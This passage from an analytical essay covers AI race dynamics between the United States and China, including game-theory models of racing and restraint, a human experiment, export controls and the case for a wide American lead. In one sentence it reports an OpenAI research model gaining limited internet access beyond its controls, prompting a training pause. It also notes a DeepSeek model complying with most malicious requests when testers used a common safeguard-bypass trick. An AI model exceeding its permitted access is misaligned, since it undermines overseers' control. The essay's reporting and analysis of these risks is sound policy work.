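| **A races** | 0.40, −0.45 | −0.375, −0.375 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, because 0.50 is more than 0.40. But if B races, A still does slightly better by racing too.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below about 2.3 and a stag hunt when C is between about 2.3 and 3.75. Racing alone beats mutual restraint when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which is true for C below about 2.3. Racing against a racer beats holding back when 0.375 − 0.25C is more than −0.15C, which is true for C below 3.75. Above 3.75, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does, because a second racer would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

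In the stag hunt, the countries need less trust in each other as C rises. When C is 2.5, a country should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 83% likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 43% when C is 3 and to 12.5% when C is 3.5. Two governments that fear catastrophe enough could therefore keep an agreement despite serious doubts about each other.

### How competition wears away safety

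The example treats racing as all or nothing, but in practice a developer can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of an AI race, which was about how much care competitors would give up.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

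A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 and very little if they range from 0 to 20.

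Suppose two teams are racing, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If their enmity is 1, the trailing team gets nothing from either a disaster or its rival's success, so it will give up almost any precaution for a chance to win. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3. It then wins the race but has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If their enmity is 0.5, the trailing team is less willing to give up precautions, and the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

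Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. In each situation they looked for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
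|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when success depends more on skill than on recklessness. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also make it more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when that capability is low, and such a team seldom wins. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever its closest rival is near, even if both are very capable. However, when enmity is low and skill counts for little, the race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

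The safest situation is one in which nobody knows even their own capability. That seemed fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how to build such an AI. It seems much less realistic now that government testers publish estimates of how many months separate American and Chinese models.

The result about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model, a better-performing state is only more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 73% of the time if decisiveness is 2 and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. The paper finds that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Two states that learn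 they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger that two states learn they are close and abandon caution. One of the paper's historical examples is Albert Einstein, who said that if he had known Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, he would have done nothing to help build the American one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model, a wider gap between rivals raises the risk if they are very hostile and lowers it if they aren't. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of the same kind of race, concludes that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is weak, the trailing state avoids a risky technology until it catches up.

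In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success, so it takes huge risks to win. They mentioned that enmity could be higher still, but they didn't consider cases where a disaster is much worse than defeat. Later authors did, and those cases are the main reason some of them think restraint is possible.

### What later models change

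Abraham and colleagues model the race to AGI as two countries each choosing a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, which covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers. By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the two countries can sustain restraint only if they think c is more than 2.

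In this model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates. A country therefore gains nothing by holding back while the other races, however terrible the catastrophe, and mutual racing is always a possible outcome. In the example with C, by contrast, a second racer makes things worse for everyone, so stopping eventually becomes the best choice whatever the other country does.

In another version of Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries play in rounds until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose acceleration would raise a country's expected payoff by 1 when AGI arrives, after allowing for the risk, but lower its ordinary returns by 0.2 in each earlier round. Restraint is then stable only while the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one in six. An agreement could therefore hold while AGI seemed distant and collapse as it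 came closer. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root adds catastrophic risks that accumulate over time and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) leaves much less room for restraint. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, a country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security, so both race. But this definition doesn't count the catastrophe that racing could cause. Its supporters would say that governments do think this way, because defeat by a rival seems immediate and loss of control seems remote. That may be true of some governments, but the mathematics can't establish what officials believe.

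Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the opposite view in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept, as people who want the United States to race usually do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. But they argue that these premises make a race terrible for everyone. A rival that expected to lose its independence might go to war first. An AI that could defeat any army would be deadly if its makers lost control of it. To gain such an advantage, it would have to improve extremely fast, leaving them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

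They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but that would make restraint always best, and their argument requires the 2 to go to the racer. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same, so a treaty would be workable even with poor verification.

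Katzke and Futerman choose these numbers without deriving them, which weakens their argument. They claim that any "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer not to build superintelligence. That claim is too strong, because in the example with C, a 15% risk of catastrophe doesn't deter either country when C is 1. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is.

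Without an agreement, a country might race even when racing endangers it. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. They will build it. But if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, they would do better to stop, even if they still didn't fully trust China.

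David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in its May 2026 draft, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Two countries are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy an AGI before the other. The first to deploy gets a prize, V, if the AGI is safe. If it isn't, both countries suffer a loss, D. Suppose the AGI is 85% likely to be safe, D is 1,000, deployment costs 10 and the loser gets none of the prize. The country that deploys can expect 0.85V − 150 − 10, while the country that waits and lets the other deploy can expect −150. Both face the same expected loss of 150 from a catastrophe, so deploying first is better whenever V is more than about 12.

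Yet deploying has a positive expected value only if V is more than about 188. If V is between 12 and about 188, both countries would rush to deploy even though each expected deployment to do it more harm than good. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D doubles, the upper limit rises to about 365 while the lower one stays at 12, so in this model a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so greater potential destruction does discourage an attack.

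The danger cancels out because Tan assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system, so his model has no outcome in which neither deploys. That may describe the last weeks of a race, when a government is sure that its rival is about to act. But it doesn't rule out that the two governments could have stopped earlier, when restraint by both would have removed the danger. Tan accepts that his model describes a race already under way, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider the choice before it begins.

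Tan also shows how fear of catastrophe can make a country race harder. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. If D is 1,000, deploying first seems to save the government an expected loss of 50, on top of winning the prize. The more it fears catastrophe, the larger this saving seems. If each side believes it is the more careful one, at least one is wrong, but both have this reason to hurry.

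The most detailed recent case for restraint comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), who ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each country's own interest. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their model has four main variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
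- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1 and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes it harder to predict who will win.

In the model, a country either pauses, with no risk of catastrophe if it wins, or races, with a 15% risk. Racing also raises its capability by 0.15 compared with pausing. The 15% draws on two surveys. In one, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. In the other, which was earlier, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Neither survey separated the risk of racing from the risk of proceeding carefully, so the 15% is ultimately the modellers' own judgement.

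They describe four "strategic worlds". Their formulas give the following boundaries when W is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| World | What the countries do | C, equal rivals | C, when one leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Doesn't occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Doesn't occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
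| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion arises because a leader that is 0.2 ahead can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning against a follower that races. The follower has little chance unless it cuts corners, so it will stop only if it fears catastrophe more than the leader does. Between equal rivals, restraint becomes possible at a lower C if the winner gains less (a lower W) or the outcome is less predictable (a higher σ). Reducing W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 lowers the value of C at which Preemption gives way to Trust from 1.6 to about 0.8.

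The model favors a moratorium more than it first appears to, because it assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real pause might last decades without making anyone safe, and governments would have to give up the benefits of superintelligence in the meantime. Someone always wins the race in the model's equations, so σ does not capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although Roussel and colleagues say it does.

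They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, which would move the world towards Trust or Safe Harmony. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments set up afterwards. These steps, most of them from 2023 and 2024, show that officials took the risk seriously enough to study it, but not that they would put avoiding it ahead of winning the race.

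### What the disagreement depends on

These authors mostly agree about how the games work but disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely racing is to cause one, and how much the winner would gain.

The first two questions have to be answered together. In the example with C, racing alone beats mutual restraint only if its risk, r, is less than 0.5 / (1 + C). If C is 1, a country should give up the chance to race alone only when the risk is above 25%. That threshold falls to 10% if C is 4 and to 1% if C is 49. Someone who thinks human extinction would be vastly worse than losing to a rival will therefore see a stag hunt even at a low risk. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand will see a prisoner's dilemma unless C is about 500 or more.

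A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar formula to argue that the heads of AI companies should already favour an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. That risk makes the race a stag hunt if they consider catastrophe more than nine times as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that they might not, because someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, and might accept a much larger risk to win.

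The winner's advantage matters just as much. If a safe loss were worth 0.5 in the example instead of 0, and mutual restraint were worth 0.75, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only when C was below about 0.7. A loser that keeps its nuclear weapons, copies the winner's technology and shares in its growth has much less reason to gamble. So the evidence that nuclear weapons would protect a country from conquest, even by a rival with much better AI, is also evidence that restraint is possible. The people who most want to race tend to expect the winner to dominate everyone. But as Katzke and Futerman point out, an AI powerful enough to do that would also be exceptionally dangerous to build in a hurry, so anyone who raises their estimate of W should usually raise C or the risk as well.

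Whether a government races also depends on its aims. Suppose it considers subjugation by its rival as bad as human extinction, so that C is 0. Racing alone is then worth 0.85. A government that wanted supremacy might value mutual restraint at only 0.5 and would race, while one that wanted only to be left alone might value it at 0.9 and would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. American and Chinese officials may understand the risks of AI and still misjudge which kind of government they are dealing with.

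### What happens when people play

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the best experiment so far, analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

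The player in front won a large prize but could then lose everything. The chance of this depended on how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

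Players responded to each other instead. In the fullest statistical models, other things being equal, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round also tended to keep choosing it. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Being ahead made players more cautious in one of the main models (p = 0.048), but the effect wasn't statistically significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). These results were exploratory and came after the original predictions had failed.

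The experiment supports the idea that each side races because the other does, but it can't settle the argument about catastrophe, because only the winner could suffer the setback. In the races that worry Armstrong, Tan and the others, a catastrophe could harm the loser too.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, in races with two to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding players didn't make them consistently more or less reckless. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated payoffs, and rewording the task without changing the rules could change their choices. Those choices are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do.

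Role-playing games with human experts might be a better guide, because players can negotiate, threaten and bluff. Katzke and Futerman cite one such game, described by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2024, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Katzke and Futerman don't say how many times the game was played or how often it ended that way.

### What the models leave out

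Most of these models have two players, each a country that acts as a single decision-maker, but companies do most of the AI development. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments can make their companies speed up or slow down. But a company also races against others in its own country, and its executives may gain a great deal from winning while suffering little of the harm from a disaster. If American companies would race each other anyway, an agreement with China would achieve nothing unless the US government could also restrain them.

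Domestic politics can lead a government to act against the national interest. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American administration that has to win an election every four years. Voters would notice the lost growth from a pause before they noticed the benefits, so the administration might reject a pause that would benefit the country over decades.

More countries could also join the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when all teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and µ is 2. Most of the models also end when one team wins, but the losers might go on to build dangerous systems of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster.

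Besides racing or stopping, governments could also slow down, spend more on safety or restrict only the most dangerous kinds of AI. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both countries do better by keeping it. A partial agreement might be easier to reach than a complete halt, but the two countries would have to agree on what it covers.

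Finally, governments may misjudge the risk or disagree about it. Suppose that in the example one government believes C is 1 and the other believes it is 3. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first won't hold back, so it races too. Better inspections wouldn't help, because the second government's suspicion is correct. To reach an agreement, it would have to convince its rival that a catastrophe would be worse than the rival thinks, and the rival would have good reason to wonder whether this was a trick to slow it down.

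## The case for one country winning by a wide margin

If two governments can't trust each other to hold back, one of them could try to get far enough ahead to slow down alone without losing its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this in 2024, in *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for it in two essays, and Anthropic published the most detailed current version in May 2026. The company wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, so that a major American advance that year would have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030.

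That would be a much bigger lead than today's. If capability doubles every eight months, a seven-month lead gives a 1.8-fold advantage, a 12-month lead gives 2.8-fold, and a 24-month lead gives eightfold.

The argument assumes that China is racing, or soon will be, and wouldn't stop if the United States did. It also holds that the United States can get far ahead and stay there, mainly because it and its allies control the supply of the best chips. The United States would then give up part of its lead to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner suggested that the leader might pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making sure people could control it. He thought a country two months ahead would never risk this, while a country two years ahead could.

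In Aschenbrenner's plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente" of democracies that would advance quickly while keeping chips from their rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries could then either become democracies and share in the benefits or face a superior military equipped with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies extra time, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

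Advocates want a democracy to hold the lead because they fear that AI could make tyranny permanent. Rulers have always needed other people to watch and arrest their opponents, and Anthropic warns that AI may remove that limit. Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy because he didn't know which values were right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. Anthropic also thinks Chinese labs are less careful. By 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When CAISI's testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But a democracy could also misuse a commanding lead, and Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

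### Whether China is racing

American leaders have said openly that they are racing, as in a congressional commission's 2024 call for a new Manhattan Project and the 2025 AI Action Plan. Joe Biden's officials thought in similar terms. Axios reporters, quoted in Transformer, wrote that every background conversation with his senior team came back to China.

Chinese policy documents, by contrast, give little attention to AGI. According to Transformer, China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term for AGI means something closer to "general-purpose AI". The government also hasn't tried to pool the country's computing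 power in one project, which it would probably have to do to build AGI first.

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. They think the real race to AGI is between American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that in a real race between countries, governments would invest heavily in frontier AI, researchers would stop moving between countries and labs would stop giving their models away.

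Some of that evidence is out of date, because Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called it a step towards superintelligence. But their budgets are small for that goal. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the time of Transformer's article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

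Chinese companies are trying to match the best American AI models, and the Chinese government wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. But there is no public evidence that the government has a project to reach superintelligence first.

Advocates can accept all this. Aschenbrenner wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, but he expected it to do so once AI began to replace programmers and companies started building trillion-dollar computing clusters. If he is right, American restraint would only delay the race.

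However, American behaviour could affect when China recognises the importance of advanced AI and how it responds. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people arguing for safety in China. One remark is weak evidence, but it illustrates Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fear that a country preparing for a race will convince its rival to join one.

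### Who gains from talk of a race

Many people who warn about China make money when others believe them. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for billions of dollars of public money, telling American intelligence officers that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI warned Washington about Chinese AI while winning military contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

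Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. When California considered a bill to make developers test powerful models before releasing them, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing at which senators from both parties talked about beating China and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

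Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", also has a commercial interest, because it would like to sell more chips to China. Chinese chipmakers gain customers when Nvidia can't sell there. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research centres that helped to shape Biden's export controls. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they want America to win but support opposite policies, so we can't tell who is right from who profits. These interests are a good reason to check what American companies say about China against Chinese sources.

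### Two races that Americans misjudged

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and the United States spent about $2 billion to build one first. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German programme stayed small. American investigators who followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg in late 1944 found papers showing how little the programme had achieved. The Manhattan Project continued and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

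The second mistake began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence estimated the following year that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet missiles to between 10 and 25. The true number was about four, and the United States had many more.

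These cases show that a country can race for years against a rival that is making little effort. But the Americans weren't necessarily foolish to worry, because in 1939 nobody could be sure that Germany would fail, and a German bomb would have been far worse than a wasted $2 billion. Advocates of an AI race can make the same argument about Chinese superintelligence. But if racing makes people more likely to lose control of AI, racing by mistake could do much more harm than wasting money.

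Americans have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably get the bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

Better intelligence about China would help in either case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI. It suggests that a government AGI project should track electricity use by Chinese data centres and chip smuggling into China. This tracking would cost very little compared with a race.

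### What export controls have achieved

A wide lead has to depend on something that rivals can't easily copy. Arbel and Tokson, who think most leads in AI don't last, accept that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest chips. Both require huge investments and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. But ideas about AI models spread through publications, products and researchers who change jobs. America's best chance of a lasting lead is therefore in chips, which is why export controls matter so much to the argument.

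The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of their main problems, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company told an interviewer that access to restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference, according to Anthropic. The shortage is real, although companies that want to buy chips have a reason to report one.

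Yet after four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only months behind. Anthropic blames evasion. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Chinese labs also copy American models by distillation (training on their outputs). Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three of these labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. But evasion doesn't fully explain why the gap is so small, because DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the original controls.

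A rough calculation shows how big a lead the controls could produce. If both countries know the same methods but the United States has 11 times as much compute, the figure Anthropic cites for tighter controls, Chinese labs would need about three and a half doublings of compute, or equivalent gains from software, to match what American labs can do now. RAND cites estimates that better software has recently had the same effect as doubling compute every six months. At that rate, Chinese labs would need 21 months if they relied on software alone, or 14 months if their supply of chips also doubled every year. Both figures are within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

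However, the 11-to-one advantage compares national totals, and American companies don't share their chips. If five of them each had a fifth of the American total while China used all its chips for one project, each American company would have 2.2 times as much compute as the Chinese project. Each company's lead would then be five to seven months, about the same as today.

American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, with the government collecting a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain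 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number. Each company had American permission to buy up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it stopped in November. A day earlier, the American government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast that this rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If the forecast is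 even roughly right, Chinese customers had been renting a great deal of computing power abroad, and the rule could slow them far more than the end of H200 sales. It is too early to know if officials can enforce it.

Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that limits on chip sales may well have encouraged Chinese companies to innovate instead of holding them back. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that China launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make advanced chips in large numbers.

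The H200 episode counted against Sacks's idea. When Washington offered better chips, Beijing refused most of them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. Beijing may have learned from the 2022 controls not to depend on American suppliers. If so, selling it chips now won't change its mind, and withholding them won't make it much keener on self-reliance than it already is.

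Tighter controls could also provoke a dangerous response from China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for ways to pressure the United States, possibly over Taiwan. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there would threaten the American lead.

China could also steal a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reach only level two or three. A company at level five can keep out the best-resourced state hackers. A theft could erase a two-year lead in models overnight, although China would still have fewer chips to run and improve the stolen model.

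A lead of about a year therefore seems achievable if the United States enforces its controls and its companies greatly improve their security. A two-year lead would be much harder, and the country has not yet kept to one policy long enough to test whether it is possible.

### Whether the leader would slow down

In theory, a bigger lead makes it easier to be cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader gives up less safety the further ahead it is. The behavior of real leaders has been less encouraging.

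OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it was well ahead of its competitors, and tested and adjusted the model until releasing it in March 2023. In July 2023, still ahead, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the research team less than a year later, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise.

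Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better example. The company used its lead in hacking ability to let selected partners repair their software first. Anthropic reports that, with the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But this delayed only the model's general release and didn't require Anthropic to stop developing more capable models.

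In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

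The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. They show that a leading company can stop without a year's lead, since OpenAI had American rivals close behind it. But OpenAI began the September pause only after a breach of its own controls. Aschenbrenner's plan would require a leader to stop for many months, perhaps because of a danger that had not yet caused any visible harm, while its newest systems seemed likely to earn enormous profits.

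Governments have been even less willing to use their lead for safety. American models were ahead when Trump returned to office, but he immediately cancelled Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since ordered the military to adopt AI quickly. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kennedy's government also kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

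The argument also has a gap, because a country's lead is not the same as a company's. Even if the best American models were two years ahead of the best Chinese ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might still be only weeks ahead of one another. A company that paused for six months would lose its customers to the others. The United States could use its lead for safety only if the government made all the leading American companies slow down together. But many of the politicians and executives who talk most about beating China oppose much milder rules.

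### Whether the leader could get good terms

Aschenbrenner thought an early AI treaty would be too easy to break. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, so neither would gain much by cheating. If both had promised to have none, a country that secretly built a few could have dominated the other. He thought limits on AI would be as fragile as that promise, since a country that broke them could be decisively ahead within months. He thought it would be better to win first and negotiate afterwards. Anthropic also thinks the prospects for talks are best when the United States has a large advantage, though it supports discussions between experts in the meantime.

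This plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting American rules, or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

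A promise from a dominant country is also hard to trust. If the United States became strong enough to impose any terms, nobody could make it keep a promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Chinese leaders would have even less reason to cooperate if they expected China to have to choose between becoming a democracy and facing a superior military, a choice Transformer attributes to Amodei. Their nuclear weapons might reassure them, but the more those weapons protected China, the less the United States could dictate to it.

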